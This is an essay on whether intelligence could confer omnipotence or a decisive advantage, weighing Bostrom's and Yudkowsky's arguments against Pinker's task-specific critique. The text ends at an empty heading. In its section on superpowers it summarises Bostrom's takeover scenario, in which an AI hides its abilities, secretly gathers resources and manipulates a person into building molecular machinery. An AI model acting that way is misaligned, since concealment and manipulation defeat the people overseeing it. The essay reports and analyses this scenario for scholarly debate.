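# Does Intelligence Confer Unlimited Power? The Omnipotence Claim and the Task-Specific View

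## The claim that enough intelligence could achieve anything

Many warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) depend on the view that intelligence is one general ability, that machines could come to have far more of it than people do, and that a being with far more of it gets what it wants. Critics reply that this view treats intelligence as a kind of magic. The best known of them, the cognitive psychologist Steven Pinker, regards an all-powerful intelligence as a fantasy. The disagreement matters because an AI that acted against people would need power, not just a motive, to succeed.

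In this debate "intelligence" usually means the ability to use information to attain goals in an environment. In 2007 the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter found that existing definitions converge on a similar idea, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They also turned it into a formula, universal intelligence, which averages an agent's success over all computable environments and gives simpler ones more weight. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI, adopted their wording in *What is Intelligence?* (2013). On this definition a machine can be intelligent without being conscious or kind. General intelligence is one system's ability to perform, or learn to perform, a wide range of tasks.

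### The argument in steps

The argument from intelligence to power runs roughly like this:

1. Intelligence is the ability to use information to attain goals.
2. One such ability serves many domains, so that the same mind can learn to farm, trade, do chemistry and wage war.
3. Machines could have far more of this ability than humans have.
4. More of it brings more knowledge and better plans.
5. More knowledge and better plans bring more control over what happens.

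People draw two conclusions from these steps and often treat them as one. The omnipotence claim is that enough intelligence could bring about any outcome an agent might want. The weaker decisive-advantage claim is that enough intelligence would let an AI prevail over humanity, even though many things would remain impossible for it, such as traveling faster than light.

No single author sets out all five steps in this order. The steps come from sixty years of writing, and different writers rely on different ones.

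### From Good's machine to Yudkowsky's definition

The British mathematician I. J. Good made the classic case for step 3. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one. Good argued that this would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

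Good even tried to price the machine. Someone had estimated that the economist J. M. Keynes was worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, and Good suggested a "megakeynes", a million times that, for the machine. He added that this value could be positive or negative, since the machine might give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely or might make humans redundant. These are enormous stakes, but Good was comparing the machine with the cleverest human at intellectual work. He argued for very little about how much such work can accomplish in the world, which is a separate question.

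Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, emphasized steps 2 and 5. "One trick cured smallpox and built airplanes and cultivated wheat and tamed fire," he wrote in the 2007 MIRI essay *The Power of Intelligence*. He argued that people underrate intelligence because they can imagine how they would carry out any one of those projects but find it incredible that a single power lies behind them all. He rejected the reply that success also takes things like charisma, guns and money, since charisma resides in the brain and humans invented guns and money. His use of "intelligence" thus covers salesmanship and strategy as well as the book learning the word usually suggests.

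The eradication of smallpox is weaker evidence for this claim than it looks. It took nearly two centuries after the first vaccine and required factories, governments and many vaccinators. Even if a single ability lay behind this work, it belonged to a whole civilisation with its stored knowledge, and it is not obvious that one mind with more intelligence would do the same thing faster.

A year later Yudkowsky offered something more exact, in a post called *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* (2008). It builds on a measure from his *Measuring Optimization Power*. Take an agent that prefers some outcomes to others, look at the outcome it gets, and ask how likely a random pick from all the possible outcomes would be to do at least as well. If that probability is *p*, the agent's optimisation power in bits is

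log₂(1/*p*).

If only one in 1,024 randomly chosen outcomes would be at least as good as the one an agent achieved, the agent has exerted 10 bits of optimization; one in about a million corresponds to 20 bits. Each additional bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good as the agent's.

Yudkowsky does not count optimisation power alone as intelligence, because an agent can hit a tiny target by using enormous resources. Evolution produced the bee and the beaver, but it took millions of real experiments. He therefore proposed dividing optimisation power by the resources the agent used. He also required intelligence to work across domains. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, could only play chess. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, while a human who has watched both can build a dam with a honeycomb structure. Combining the two requirements,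 he defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization".

The economist Robin Hanson objected in the comments that dividing by "resources" makes little sense. How well a system does at a task depends on many inputs, and the hard part is deciding which of them counts as its intelligence and how to combine very different tasks. Yudkowsky answered that a creative mind often skips the intermediate tasks and finds another route to what it wants, so a chart of fixed tasks would miss what he was trying to measure. He may be right, but his answer doesn't solve Hanson's problem. Twenty bits at chess and twenty bits at diplomacy can't be combined until somebody decides how much each domain counts, and without such weights "far more of it", in step 3, has no agreed unit.

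### Superpowers, prediction and steering

The philosopher Nick Bostrom saw this difficulty and avoided it by defining a superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest", a definition Fitch quotes to him in an interview in *Letter from Utopia*. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom writes that if somebody established that a future AI had an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what it could do. It might only have a set of special tricks for passing intelligence tests.

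So he listed tasks that would matter in a struggle for control, and called outstanding ability at any of them a superpower. There are six:

- intelligence amplification, or making itself smarter
- strategizing
- social manipulation
- hacking
- technology research
- economic productivity

*Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, explains that an ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. Outclassing every individual hacker would not be enough. This makes part of step 5 true by definition, since an AI with the strategizing superpower can out-plan everyone else put together. It is still an open question whether anything could reach that level, and how much of the progress towards it could come from thinking.

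Bostrom answers that one superpower can lead to the others. For example, an AI that excels at AI research could write itself the social skills it lacks. In his takeover scenario, programmers build a "seed AI" that learns to improve itself. It then prepares in secret, hiding its abilities and gathering money and computers, and acts openly only when it no longer needs secrecy. He illustrates this with a story from Yudkowsky in which an AI designs proteins, orders the DNA for them by post, persuades a gullible person to mix the vials, and builds up from there to molecular machinery. Bostrom points out that only the molecular design requires superhuman ability, since people fool strangers over the internet every day. He offers the details only as illustration, but the story still depends on the AI getting the chemistry right without years of failed experiments, which is a large assumption. The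 computer scientist Ernest Davis, reviewing the book, objected more generally that Bostrom assumes a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power.

The most recent full statement is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. On the book's website, in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, they divide the work of intelligence into prediction, which is anticipating what will happen, and steering, which is bringing about a chosen result. The stock market predicts share prices and the chess program Stockfish steers chess games, both of which are narrow domains.

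Predictions can be scored objectively. If a forecaster gave probability *p* to what then happened, the forecast can be scored as log *p*, a rule under which honest probabilities get the best score on average. Steering can be scored only once someone specifies the goal, since two equally skilled generals may want opposite things. The distinction lines up well with steps 4 and 5, because prediction is a matter of knowledge and steering is a matter of control. Yudkowsky and Soares do not treat the two as independent, however. They write that predicting the physical world well sometimes requires designing and running experiments, and that someone halfway through building the apparatus may find that it needs stronger magnets. This sensible point also means that step 4 is not purely a matter of thought.

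### Does anyone claim omnipotence?

In a chapter drafted for the volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) comes closest to claiming that enough intelligence could achieve anything. He writes that a friendly AI with molecular nanotechnology, meaning machinery that builds things to atomic precision, would presumably be powerful enough to solve any problem that can be solved "either by moving atoms or by creative thinking". This covers only problems that can be solved in those ways, and he assumes that the AI already has an extraordinary tool in addition to its intelligence.

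Bostrom makes a claim almost as strong on different grounds. He argues that a superintelligence with no intelligent opposition could eventually develop every technology useful to it and settle a large part of the reachable universe. He also calculates a limit. Because nothing travels faster than light and the expansion of space is speeding up, probes at half the speed of light could reach about 6 × 10¹⁸ stars, and probes at 99 per cent of it about 2 × 10²⁰. His argument depends much less on intelligence than on time and the absence of opponents, since he thinks humanity could do the same with the abilities it has today if it were patient, careful about catastrophes and free of rivals.

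Elsewhere these writers reject omnipotence outright. In his 2008 post, Yudkowsky accepts the no-free-lunch theorems, which rule out a mind that does well in every possible universe. He says that what a mind can do depends on its prior, the weight it gives each hypothesis before seeing any data. He adds that even a suitcase bomb needs a few kilograms of matter, and that between two equal intelligences the wealthier usually wins. The AI researcher François Chollet had accused believers in an intelligence explosion of treating intelligence as a superpower that works regardless of its situation. Yudkowsky replied, in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), that no major technical voice in the field that he knew of, including himself and Bostrom, held that view. He and Soares also grant that no finite mind can be perfectly efficient.

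So none of them defends the literal claim, but their replies to objections can still imply it. When someone names an obstacle, they often answer that a much smarter mind would find some way round it that nobody can foresee. Yudkowsky gives the example of a person in 1517 who is shown the design of a modern air conditioner. That person could not recognise it as a way to cool a house, because it relies on a relation between temperature and pressure that nobody had yet discovered. The example shows that people who know less can fail to recognise a working solution, but not that every obstacle has one. The same person might have asked for a perpetual motion machine, and physics since then has only strengthened the case that none can be built. The reply that a smarter mind would find a way is a guess that may well be right about a particular obstacle, but applying it to every obstacle amounts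 to claiming omnipotence.

*Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For “Magic” Is Pretty Low* argues more cautiously that intelligence cannot override the laws of physics, but that some people already do things that look impossible to everyone else. Trevor Rainbolt, who guesses where photographs were taken, correctly identified a picture of nothing but blue sky as taken in Indonesia. His example is a fair warning against being confident about what cannot be done, but his skill is very specialised and does not give him any particular power over the places he identifies.

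The risk arguments need only the decisive-advantage claim. To defeat humanity an AI has to beat particular opponents with particular weaknesses, and it can fail at any number of other things. Yudkowsky and Soares write as much in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*: strong superiority on just one or two dimensions "may suffice for a decisive advantage". Their precedent is the Spanish conquistadors, who came to dominate other peoples with a relatively small lead in technology and planning and the same kind of brain. (The conquistadors also had smallpox and many thousands of local allies on their side, so intelligence can't take all the credit.)

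People who warn about AI risk don't claim that a superintelligence would be omnipotent, so pointing out that nothing is omnipotent does not answer them, but their weaker claim still has to be shown to be true. Bostrom stresses that power over others is relative, and in his scenario the superintelligence has no peers. The contest would be different in a world with several comparable AIs, some of them working for the defence. The risk arguments also need a premise about motive. In *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, Soares told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that the most likely result of building an AI better than the best human at every mental task is that everybody dies. He explained why to the podcast host Spencer Greenberg (2025) in *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?*, saying that such systems would rearrange the world for strange purposes of their own and people would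 die as a side effect. Whether they would have such purposes is a separate dispute from whether they could carry them out.

### The task-specific view

The task-specific view, the main rival to this picture, disputes step 2. It holds that intelligence is a set of mechanisms, each useful for particular goals and environments, rather than one quantity that a system can have more or less of. Pinker holds a version of this view. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who debated the matter with him, reports that Pinker firmly denies that "superintelligence" is a coherent concept, although he defends *g*, the statistical factor that summarises how people's scores on different mental tests rise and fall together. Chollet's version, in the essay that Yudkowsky answered, is that an octopus is specialised in being an octopus and a human in being human. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet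 later warned against measuring intelligence by skill at any given task, because a developer can give a system as much skill as they like by supplying unlimited prior knowledge or training data.

If the task-specific view is right, step 3 is also doubtful, because there is no single capacity that machines could have far more of. The omnipotence claim would then fail, but the decisive-advantage claim might still hold. A machine with a few dozen separate mechanisms, each superhuman at some part of a conflict, could be dangerous without having general intelligence.

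The no-free-lunch theorems are theoretical evidence on step 2, and language models are practical evidence, since people use a single model for thousands of unrelated tasks. Step 4 depends on how much a mind can infer from what it observes. A falling apple and a pinball machine are useful tests of this because some tasks have a performance ceiling that no agent can exceed, however intelligent it is. Another essay called *The Power of Intelligence* expects such a ceiling on predicting how a human brain will behave.

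Step 5 has the most evidence and the most disagreement. Human dominance over other apes is the one large natural experiment on the effects of a gap in intelligence. Chess games in which the stronger player starts with fewer pieces show how much skill can make up for a lack of material. Mathematics is mostly thinking, while medicine also requires work such as clinical trials, which may limit the pace of the whole process. Persuasion experiments test whether ability gives power over people, which an AI that can't act physically would need early on.

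## Steven Pinker's critique and the replies to it

Pinker has argued against the idea of an all-powerful machine since 2018. He disputes step 2, the idea that one ability serves many domains. If he is right, "far more intelligence" can only mean "more and better tools". He made the case in a chapter on threats to the species in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), a book about human progress, and Popular Science published an adapted version of the chapter as *We're told to fear robots*.

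### A contraption of gadgets

Pinker rejects the idea that intelligence is a potion that beings have in different amounts. On this view, animals have a little, humans have more, and a future computer will have still more, so it will do to humans what humans did to animals. Pinker thinks this makes about as much sense as worrying that jet planes, which already fly better than eagles, will one day swoop down and seize our cattle.

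Pinker describes intelligence as "a contraption of gadgets", meaning software modules that each hold knowledge of how to pursue certain goals in a certain domain. People come with modules for finding food, charming mates, bringing up children and getting about. Programmers can give a computer some human abilities, such as recognising faces, leave out others, such as charming mates, and add some that no human has, such as simulating the climate. On this account, human intelligence has no single level, so nobody can say when AI will "exceed human-level intelligence".

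The gadgets also need different knowledge for different problems. Pinker holds that a real mind has to learn about the world "one domain at a time", unlike Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that calculates the whole future from the state of every particle. A real mind has to form explanations and test them, and a faster chip does not remove that need. Reading the whole internet would not make a machine omniscient either, since the data there is finite.

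Pinker cited the AI programs of 2018 as evidence. One captioned a picture of an impending plane crash "An airplane is parked on the tarmac", and game-playing programs failed when someone slightly changed the scoring. These examples showed that the programs were brittle but much less about the nature of intelligence, because a believer in general intelligence could say that the programs failed for lack of it. Pinker added that, as far as he knew, nobody was trying to build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human abilities. He was mistaken, since both DeepMind and OpenAI had already made AGI their stated aim.

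Pinker also argues that being smart is not the same as wanting something, and that a designed machine need not share the urge to dominate that natural selection gave humans. His critics mostly agree, but answer that a machine without that urge could still harm people in the way of its goals.

Pinker's view of the mind as a set of gadgets is much older than his interest in AI risk. In *How the Mind Works* (1997), he described the mind as a set of mental organs, or modules, that natural selection shaped for the problems of a foraging life. One module deals with physical objects, another with living things, and another with other people's beliefs and desires. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, whose *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) had made modules a central topic in cognitive science, thought Pinker had taken the idea too far. In *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), he argued that modules explain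 perception well but open-ended reasoning badly, because a fact from any domain may turn out to matter in any other.

Pinker's theory that the mind is made of specialized modules allows for abilities beyond foraging. He explained science and law by the human ability to combine ideas without limit and to reuse old faculties by metaphor, so that people think about abstract things with machinery that evolved for reasoning about space and force. A mind made of modules can therefore have general intelligence. In his later arguments about AI, Pinker often moves from what a mind consists of to how much it can do, which is a separate question.

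### From many goals to many intelligences

Pinker stated his view more exactly in a June 2022 essay, which Aaronson published on his blog with his own reply as *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022). They were debating whether larger language models would lead to AGI. Pinker proposed defining intelligence as "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment". His opponents define it in almost the same words, but he drew the opposite conclusion from the definition.

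His example is basketball. A strategy that is intelligent for a player who wants to win is stupid for one who wants to throw the game, and a strategy that is smart under the rules of the professional league may be stupid under college rules. The argument then goes like this:

1. A strategy is intelligent only relative to a goal and an environment.
2. Goals are neither intelligent nor unintelligent, so something outside the system has to supply them.
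3. No physical system knows all the laws of the world it inhabits.
4. Therefore "there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments".

Pinker infers that there will never be an omnipotent superintelligence, only better and better gadgets.

The premises are plausible, but the conclusion does not follow from them. Andrew Gauthier, a reader of the blog, pointed out that Pinker moves from a claim about strategies to a claim about the system that produces them. One basketball player can learn both sets of rules and play well under each. The same player could also try to lose if offered a large enough bribe. Similarly, the right answer to an addition depends on the two numbers, and there are infinitely many pairs of numbers, but this does not mean there are infinitely many kinds of addition. One adding machine handles all the pairs because it takes the numbers as input. A mind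 might take goals and facts about its surroundings as input in much the same way.

Premise 3 is a good reason to reject the omnipotence claim, because a system that doesn't know every law can't do well at every goal in every environment. But it doesn't rule out a single system that does well at most of the goals people care about, in the one world they live in.

Pinker's definition gives some support to the other side. He explains that "use information" is shorthand for computations that embody logic, cause and effect, and statistical regularities. These are the same in basketball as in banking, so a mechanism that handled them well would be useful almost anywhere. In 2018 he also insisted that intelligence includes the ability to choose the action that best satisfies conflicting goals, which is a very general ability.

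Pinker's remaining argument rests on two predictions, one about engineering and one about economics. The first is that no single mechanism may work well across many domains. The second is that nobody may want one, and Pinker asks who cares whether the best driver of an autonomous vehicle would also make a good baby-sitter. These are empirical claims that don't follow from a definition, and language models are evidence against both. His point about knowledge holds up better. A machine that could learn any subject would still have to learn each one, and it might know rather little at a given moment.

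### Russell and the game of Go

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, answered the same argument in the Future of Life Institute podcast *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell* (2020). Pinker said he did not believe there is a power called intelligence on which we can compare a squirrel or an octopus with a human, and then imagine something with even more of it. Russell agreed that there is no single continuum but denied that anyone needs one. He said that people who call humans more intelligent than chimpanzees are speaking "in broad brush", and that the comparison is reasonable even though chimpanzees can memorise strings of digits that humans can't.

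Suppose two systems attempt the same hundred tasks. If one does at least as well on all of them and better on some, it ranks above the other, and nobody has to decide how much each task counts. If it does worse on three or four, only odd weights would reverse the ranking. Hanson's complaint that intelligence has no agreed unit becomes serious when each system does better on about half the tasks, as might happen with an octopus and a squirrel. It matters much less when one system does better on nearly all of them, which is the case that people who warn about superintelligence have in mind.

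Russell then offered a way to think about generality without defining it. Take a problem that machines already solve better than people, such as the board game Go. List the restrictions that make it easy, and ask what would happen if researchers relaxed them one by one and kept the same quality of decision. His list looks roughly like this:

| | Go | Ordinary life |
|---|---|---|
| What the player can see | The whole board | A small part of the world; the player must infer the rest |
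| The rules | Known in advance | Partly unknown; the player learns them along the way |
| Choices at any moment | A couple of hundred legal moves | About 600 muscles, each able to act some ten times a second |
| Length | A couple of hundred moves | Plans that last for years |

On these figures, a human body could make 6,000 muscle movements a second, or about a trillion in just over five years. People plan in large steps, such as taking a course or doing a PhD, and break each step into smaller ones when they come to it, rather than planning every movement. Russell thought that AI still lacked a good way to form such hierarchies. But he pointed out that after mastering Go, AI researchers look for methods that work on a whole class of problems, and then on a wider class, rather than moving on to chess with three queens. He imagined this research eventually leading to a machine that anticipates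 everything an opposing general tries. Russell called this conceivable but not necessarily plausible, and said that it would take major breakthroughs.

Pinker first responded that comparisons with rival generals and with chimpanzees assume that a smarter system would compete with people at all. He did not address the Go argument itself, but he came closer later in the conversation, when he said that programmers can't take account of the "fantastically chaotic and unpredictable reactions of humans" and that a machine can't know the physical world without experiments, which can run only as fast as physical processes allow. He also argued that if the world is so complicated that engineers can't foresee every way an AI might fail, as Russell had cautioned, the same complications make superintelligence hard to achieve. Russell granted that no machine could predict somebody's words a hundred years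 ahead, but replied that an AI could have enormous effects on the world without being able to make such predictions.

Pinker's rejoinder is better than it may sound, because the restrictions are connected. The best Go programs became superhuman by playing millions of games against themselves, which was possible because the rules of Go are complete and a computer can play a game in moments. Without known rules and a visible board, much of that practice would be impossible, as it is for a general, who can't fight the same war a million times.

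DeepMind's MuZero, published in 2020, overcame some earlier restrictions. It reached superhuman strength at Go and chess and mastered dozens of Atari games without being given the rules. It still practised in simulators, and its engineers trained a separate copy for each game. Pinker could fairly call each trained copy a gadget, and Russell could fairly answer that one learning method had produced them all. Whether MuZero counts as "one mechanism" therefore depends on whether the phrase refers to the learning method or to the trained copies.

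### Einstein, a thousand times faster

Aaronson admits that he has no principled definition of superintelligence, but he offers an example that he expects almost anyone to accept. It is an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would have said but thinks a thousand times faster. If it started with the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours. General relativity, which took Einstein another ten years, would take it less than four more days. After a year it would have had a thousand years' worth of Einstein's thoughts.

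If thinking is a form of computation, programmers could in principle build such a machine by simulating Einstein's brain neuron by neuron. Pinker can hardly object to that premise, since he defended it in *How the Mind Works*. Aaronson then adds sped-up versions of the mathematicians John von Neumann and Srinivasa Ramanujan, of Jane Austen, and of Pinker himself, all able to work with thousands of copies of one another. He thinks they would quickly become the leading intellectual force on Earth. Since we can describe something that would clearly count as superintelligence, he concludes, whether anyone can achieve it is a question of engineering, not philosophy.

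"In many areas Einstein was no Einstein," Pinker replied. Einstein was less impressive on quantum physics, and in the early 1950s he said that only a world government could save mankind from destroying itself. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the United States to threaten the Soviet Union with nuclear bombing unless it submitted to such a government. Few people would consider a machine that gave this advice in nanoseconds superintelligent. Pinker argues that brilliance is a mechanism that does particular things in particular ways, so running it faster yields only more of those things.

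Pinker's argument works well against the claim of omnipotence. It is weaker as an answer to Aaronson, who never said that his machine would be good at everything. Another reader, Mateus Araújo, remarked that a machine that could come up with relativity in a couple of hours would be enough for him.

Pinker's second objection was that searching possible scientific theories a thousand times faster would hardly help, because their number grows exponentially with their complexity. This is correct for a blind search. If theories are written as strings of bits, there are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits. Since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, a searcher a thousand times faster could get through theories about ten bits longer in the same time, and ten bits is little more than one typed character.

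Aaronson accused Pinker of a "switcheroo", because the simulated Einstein already has Einstein's talent for finding short cuts before anyone speeds it up. Aaronson is right about this. The copy would find in four days whatever Einstein would have found in ten years of thinking, however many wrong theories there are. Pinker's arithmetic is relevant to how much harder a theory the copy could find, but nobody knows how quickly difficulty rises for a mind like Einstein's. Aaronson allowed that Einstein might have achieved little more in another thousand years, but he called this a radical position that needs an argument.

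Pinker's remaining objection was that scientists also have to wait for experiments, so speeding them up a thousandfold would not speed up science by as much. Araújo replied that the mechanics and electromagnetism on which special relativity rests were in place by 1862, so a fast enough thinker could have developed the theory 43 years early. The example is attractive but benefits from hindsight. In 1862 physicists had many puzzles and no sign that this one would overturn their ideas of space and time. Later experiments, such as Albert Michelson and Edward Morley's failure in 1887 to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, helped to show where the problem was.

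Ernest Davis, who had criticized Bostrom's book, sided with Pinker. He imagined a mediocre scientist of 1910 who rejected relativity and did not believe in atoms. Run a thousand times faster, this scientist would write thousands of mediocre papers, even though he might have scored as well as Einstein on an IQ test. Davis argued that a sped-up Jane Austen might write *Pride and Prejudice* in a few minutes, but that her later novels also needed more years of living. Aaronson asked what Davis would say if the simulated Austen did write a thousand more novels, and literary scholars who did not know which were hers judged them just as good. Aaronson came to think that their whole disagreement was about "the power or powerlessness of pure intellectual ability to shape the world".

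In another reply, Aaronson granted nearly all of Pinker's position. He supposed that every AI remains a tool with a narrow job, such as proving the Riemann hypothesis or writing a hit romantic comedy, but that for each job some tool beats the best humans. No important task would then need people, who would live in something like a giant preschool or retirement home run by machines. This scenario is consistent with the gadget theory, but it doesn't sound much safer. It does differ from the decisive-advantage claim in one way, since a collection of superhuman tools is not an opponent unless something puts them to work together.

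### Superpowers and computers

A month later, Aaronson published a second round of the debate as *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*. In it Pinker, who considers *g* irrelevant to AI, argued that "superintelligence", like the "superpower" of comic books, is a list of imagined feats with no common mechanism behind it. Anyone can define "superpower" as flight, X-ray vision, heat vision, great speed and near-invulnerability, and would recognise Superman on meeting him. It doesn't follow that some advanced physiology produces all these feats together, or that a large enough dose of steroids would teach an athlete to fly. Machines already fly and see with X-rays, but each uses its own technology, and an engineer studying "superpower" would learn nothing useful about any of them.

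Bostrom expects any one of his six superpowers to lead to the others, so they don't need a common mechanism to start with. Skill at programming, for example, helps in building a program that does something else. Pinker's analogy leaves this out, because flight doesn't help anyone develop X-ray vision.

Aaronson replied that Pinker was conflating two complaints, that superintelligence is an incoherent concept and that physics rules it out. In Aaronson's view, a concept is coherent if people would recognise an instance of it, so even a perpetual motion machine is coherent. On the physical question, he thinks the evidence is against Pinker. The width of the birth canal, the need to move about and limited energy all constrained the size of the human brain, and nothing in ancestral life rewarded a talent for algebraic number theory. It would be a strange coincidence if evolution had still come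 close to the physical limit on intelligence. Pinker answered that "I'd know it if I saw it" is a poor test in science, since somebody could say the same of a square circle. By "incoherent" he meant that superintelligence corresponds to no single phenomenon in the world and is only a projection of the imagination.

Aaronson then imagined a 19th-century sceptic who hears about a future device for talking to friends, playing music, reading books, keeping a calendar, ordering food and doing difficult sums. The sceptic asks why anyone would bundle such different abilities into one machine, as if the same superpower lay behind them all. The objection sounds sensible but is wrong, because a computer can do everything on the list by following stored instructions.

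This is the best of the replies to Pinker, because it gives a real case in which one mechanism produces feats that seemed to have nothing in common. It can't show that one mechanism would also produce the feats of a superintelligence. A computer is also general only in a limited way, since programmers had to write the music player and the calendar separately. One could describe a smartphone as a contraption of gadgets that run on the same chip. For step 2, the machine would have to learn or write its own programs.

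Pinker had already sent Aaronson an opposing example. People in the 1960s looked forward to nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners. Physics allows them, but they would be very difficult to make and hardly worth having, so they will almost certainly never exist. He added that people who talk of machines surpassing humans at "everything" forget how hard a single task can be. Driving has a simple goal and only three degrees of freedom in its output, yet self-driving cars still seemed years if not decades away after enormous investment. Aaronson thought this was a dispute about timescales. In his view, the same advice would have been sound for computer designers at the start of a century of work, but it would not have been an objection to the machine they eventually built.

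The timescale for driving was short, at least in some cities. Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) that Waymo's driverless cars were giving more than half a million rides a week, and that the company's own analysis found they had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Waymo's engineers spent years working on driving in particular, which gives some support to Pinker's task-specific view.

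### The charge of straw men

Some critics say Pinker has not engaged with the real arguments at all. Émile Torres, a writer on existential risk who then published as Phil Torres, criticized the chapter in *Enlightenment Now* at length, accusing Pinker of quoting people out of context and rebutting positions that no serious researcher holds. Torres also objected that Pinker had counted Stuart Russell among the experts who were not worried. Pinker replied in January 2019 in an email that the blog Why Evolution Is True published. He wrote that Torres had appealed to authority instead of defending the claim that AI is a threat, and that Russell's own article gave reasons for optimism. He also argued that nobody would build a machine with the single goal of making paperclips, a standard example in the field, when even a food processor has a safety guard.

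Russell made the same charge directly to Pinker on the Future of Life Institute podcast. He said the paperclip machine was a philosophical thought experiment and that Bostrom never considered it a likely way for humanity to end. Pinker replied that another of his examples, an AI that gives people tumours to find a cure for cancer, came from Russell's own book. Russell answered that the number of goals doesn't matter, because however many the designers list, together they amount to a ranking of possible futures, and the designers will always have left something out.

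He also accused Pinker of using "intelligent" to mean "behaves in the way people would wish". This criticism seems fair. Pinker calls a machine that pursues one goal at all costs self-evidently unintelligent, so by his usage no superintelligence could ruin the world by following its instructions too literally. But a powerful planner that did this would be just as dangerous whether or not it counted as intelligent.

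The wider charge, that Pinker attacks views his opponents do not hold, is only half right. He does repeatedly bring up omniscient, omnipotent machines, which the main writers on AI risk do not believe in. But he also attacks the idea that intelligence lies on a single scale, and people do extrapolate along such a scale from mice to humans to machines. Bostrom himself doubted that one could tell from an IQ score what an AI could do.

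Other writers have shared Pinker's skepticism. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that intelligence has many dimensions, that "smarter than humans" is therefore a meaningless phrase, and that neither people nor machines have general-purpose minds. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, writing in the *New York Times* in 2019, doubted that anyone could separate a pure intelligence from the common sense, emotions and values that come with it in humans. Her suspicion that intelligence and goals are inseparable is in tension with Pinker's argument that they are easy to separate and that a smart machine therefore need not want to dominate anyone.

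The computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) makes a sceptical case that doesn't rely on a theory of this kind. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he argues that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine or whether it is possible, and that larger language models won't be nearly enough. This is a forecast about technology, and it could be wrong even if Pinker were right about gadgets, since engineers might build many superhuman gadgets and connect them.

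### Has Pinker changed his mind?

Language models have improved enormously since Pinker's exchange with Aaronson, and he has continued to write about AI. In March 2023 he discussed it by email with the commentator Richard Hanania, who wondered whether arguments over *g* had led people to think of intelligence as a linear scale running across species and machines. In his part of the correspondence, Pinker complained that believers in the AI threat add one dubious assumption to another, multiplying their ignorance at every step. The economist Tyler Cowen posted the passage on Marginal Revolution as *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023).

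Pinker said more that December in a Quillette interview, *There's Nothing Mystical About the Idea that Ideas Change History* (2023). He repeated his earlier view that people mistake intelligence for "a magical power rather than a gadget", and that no system could work out a cure for cancer from first principles or outsmart eight billion humans. But he also conceded that language models had learned subtle points of grammar from examples alone, without built-in rules, which he would have thought unlikely. He called it "a stretch" to deny that they are intelligent in some way.

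Language was always one of the best cases for special-purpose machinery in the mind. Pinker defended this case for children by pointing out that a child would need about 30,000 years of listening to hear as much language as language models had taken in. That is a good reason to think children learn in some other way, but it gives no reassurance about machines, which can read that much text in a few months.

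In September 2026 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) because he considers formal debates a spectator sport, and he stood by his view that most of the doom scenarios are preposterous. He also restated his argument that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is "good at solving some problems but not others", and that what it can know depends on observation and experiment. This is milder than his 2022 claim that the concept of general intelligence is meaningless, because even a machine that beat every human at nine tasks out of ten would be good at some problems and not others. Pinker nevertheless presents it as a summary of his old argument.

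Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied that he needed no theory of intelligence. He argued that OpenAI's GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent still, and that the series will at some point pass human beings. He expects progress to level off eventually but sees no compelling reason for it to stop just short of the human level. Russell made the same kind of broad-brush comparison, but Alexander's example is better because GPT-6 beats GPT-3 at nearly everything, so the comparison doesn't depend on how different abilities are weighted. His reply answers the first half of Pinker's sentence but not the half about observation and experiment, which concerns what a mind can find out and how fast. Ranking models by intelligence does not settle that.

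Pinker returned to the subject in November with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). He opens with a scenario in which a superintelligent AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and he places the work in line with the scepticism of *Enlightenment Now*. His view of what intelligence is has barely changed in eight years, although the brittle programs he first cited to support it are long out of date.

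## The no-free-lunch theorem and the ideal general agent

Pinker argued from a definition that there are as many intelligences as goals and environments. The no-free-lunch theorems, from the 1990s, seem to prove the same thing. They state that, averaged over every possible problem, all methods of learning or searching do equally well, and no better than random guessing. If that average were the right measure, no machine could be better than another at problems in general, and step 2 of the argument, that one ability serves many domains, would fail.

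David Wolpert, now at the Santa Fe Institute, proved the theorem about learning in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996). He showed that for any two learning algorithms there are, loosely speaking, "as many" possible targets on which the first does better as there are on which the second does. In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997), Wolpert and Macready proved a similar result for optimisation, the search for the best of many options.

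### Eight possible rules

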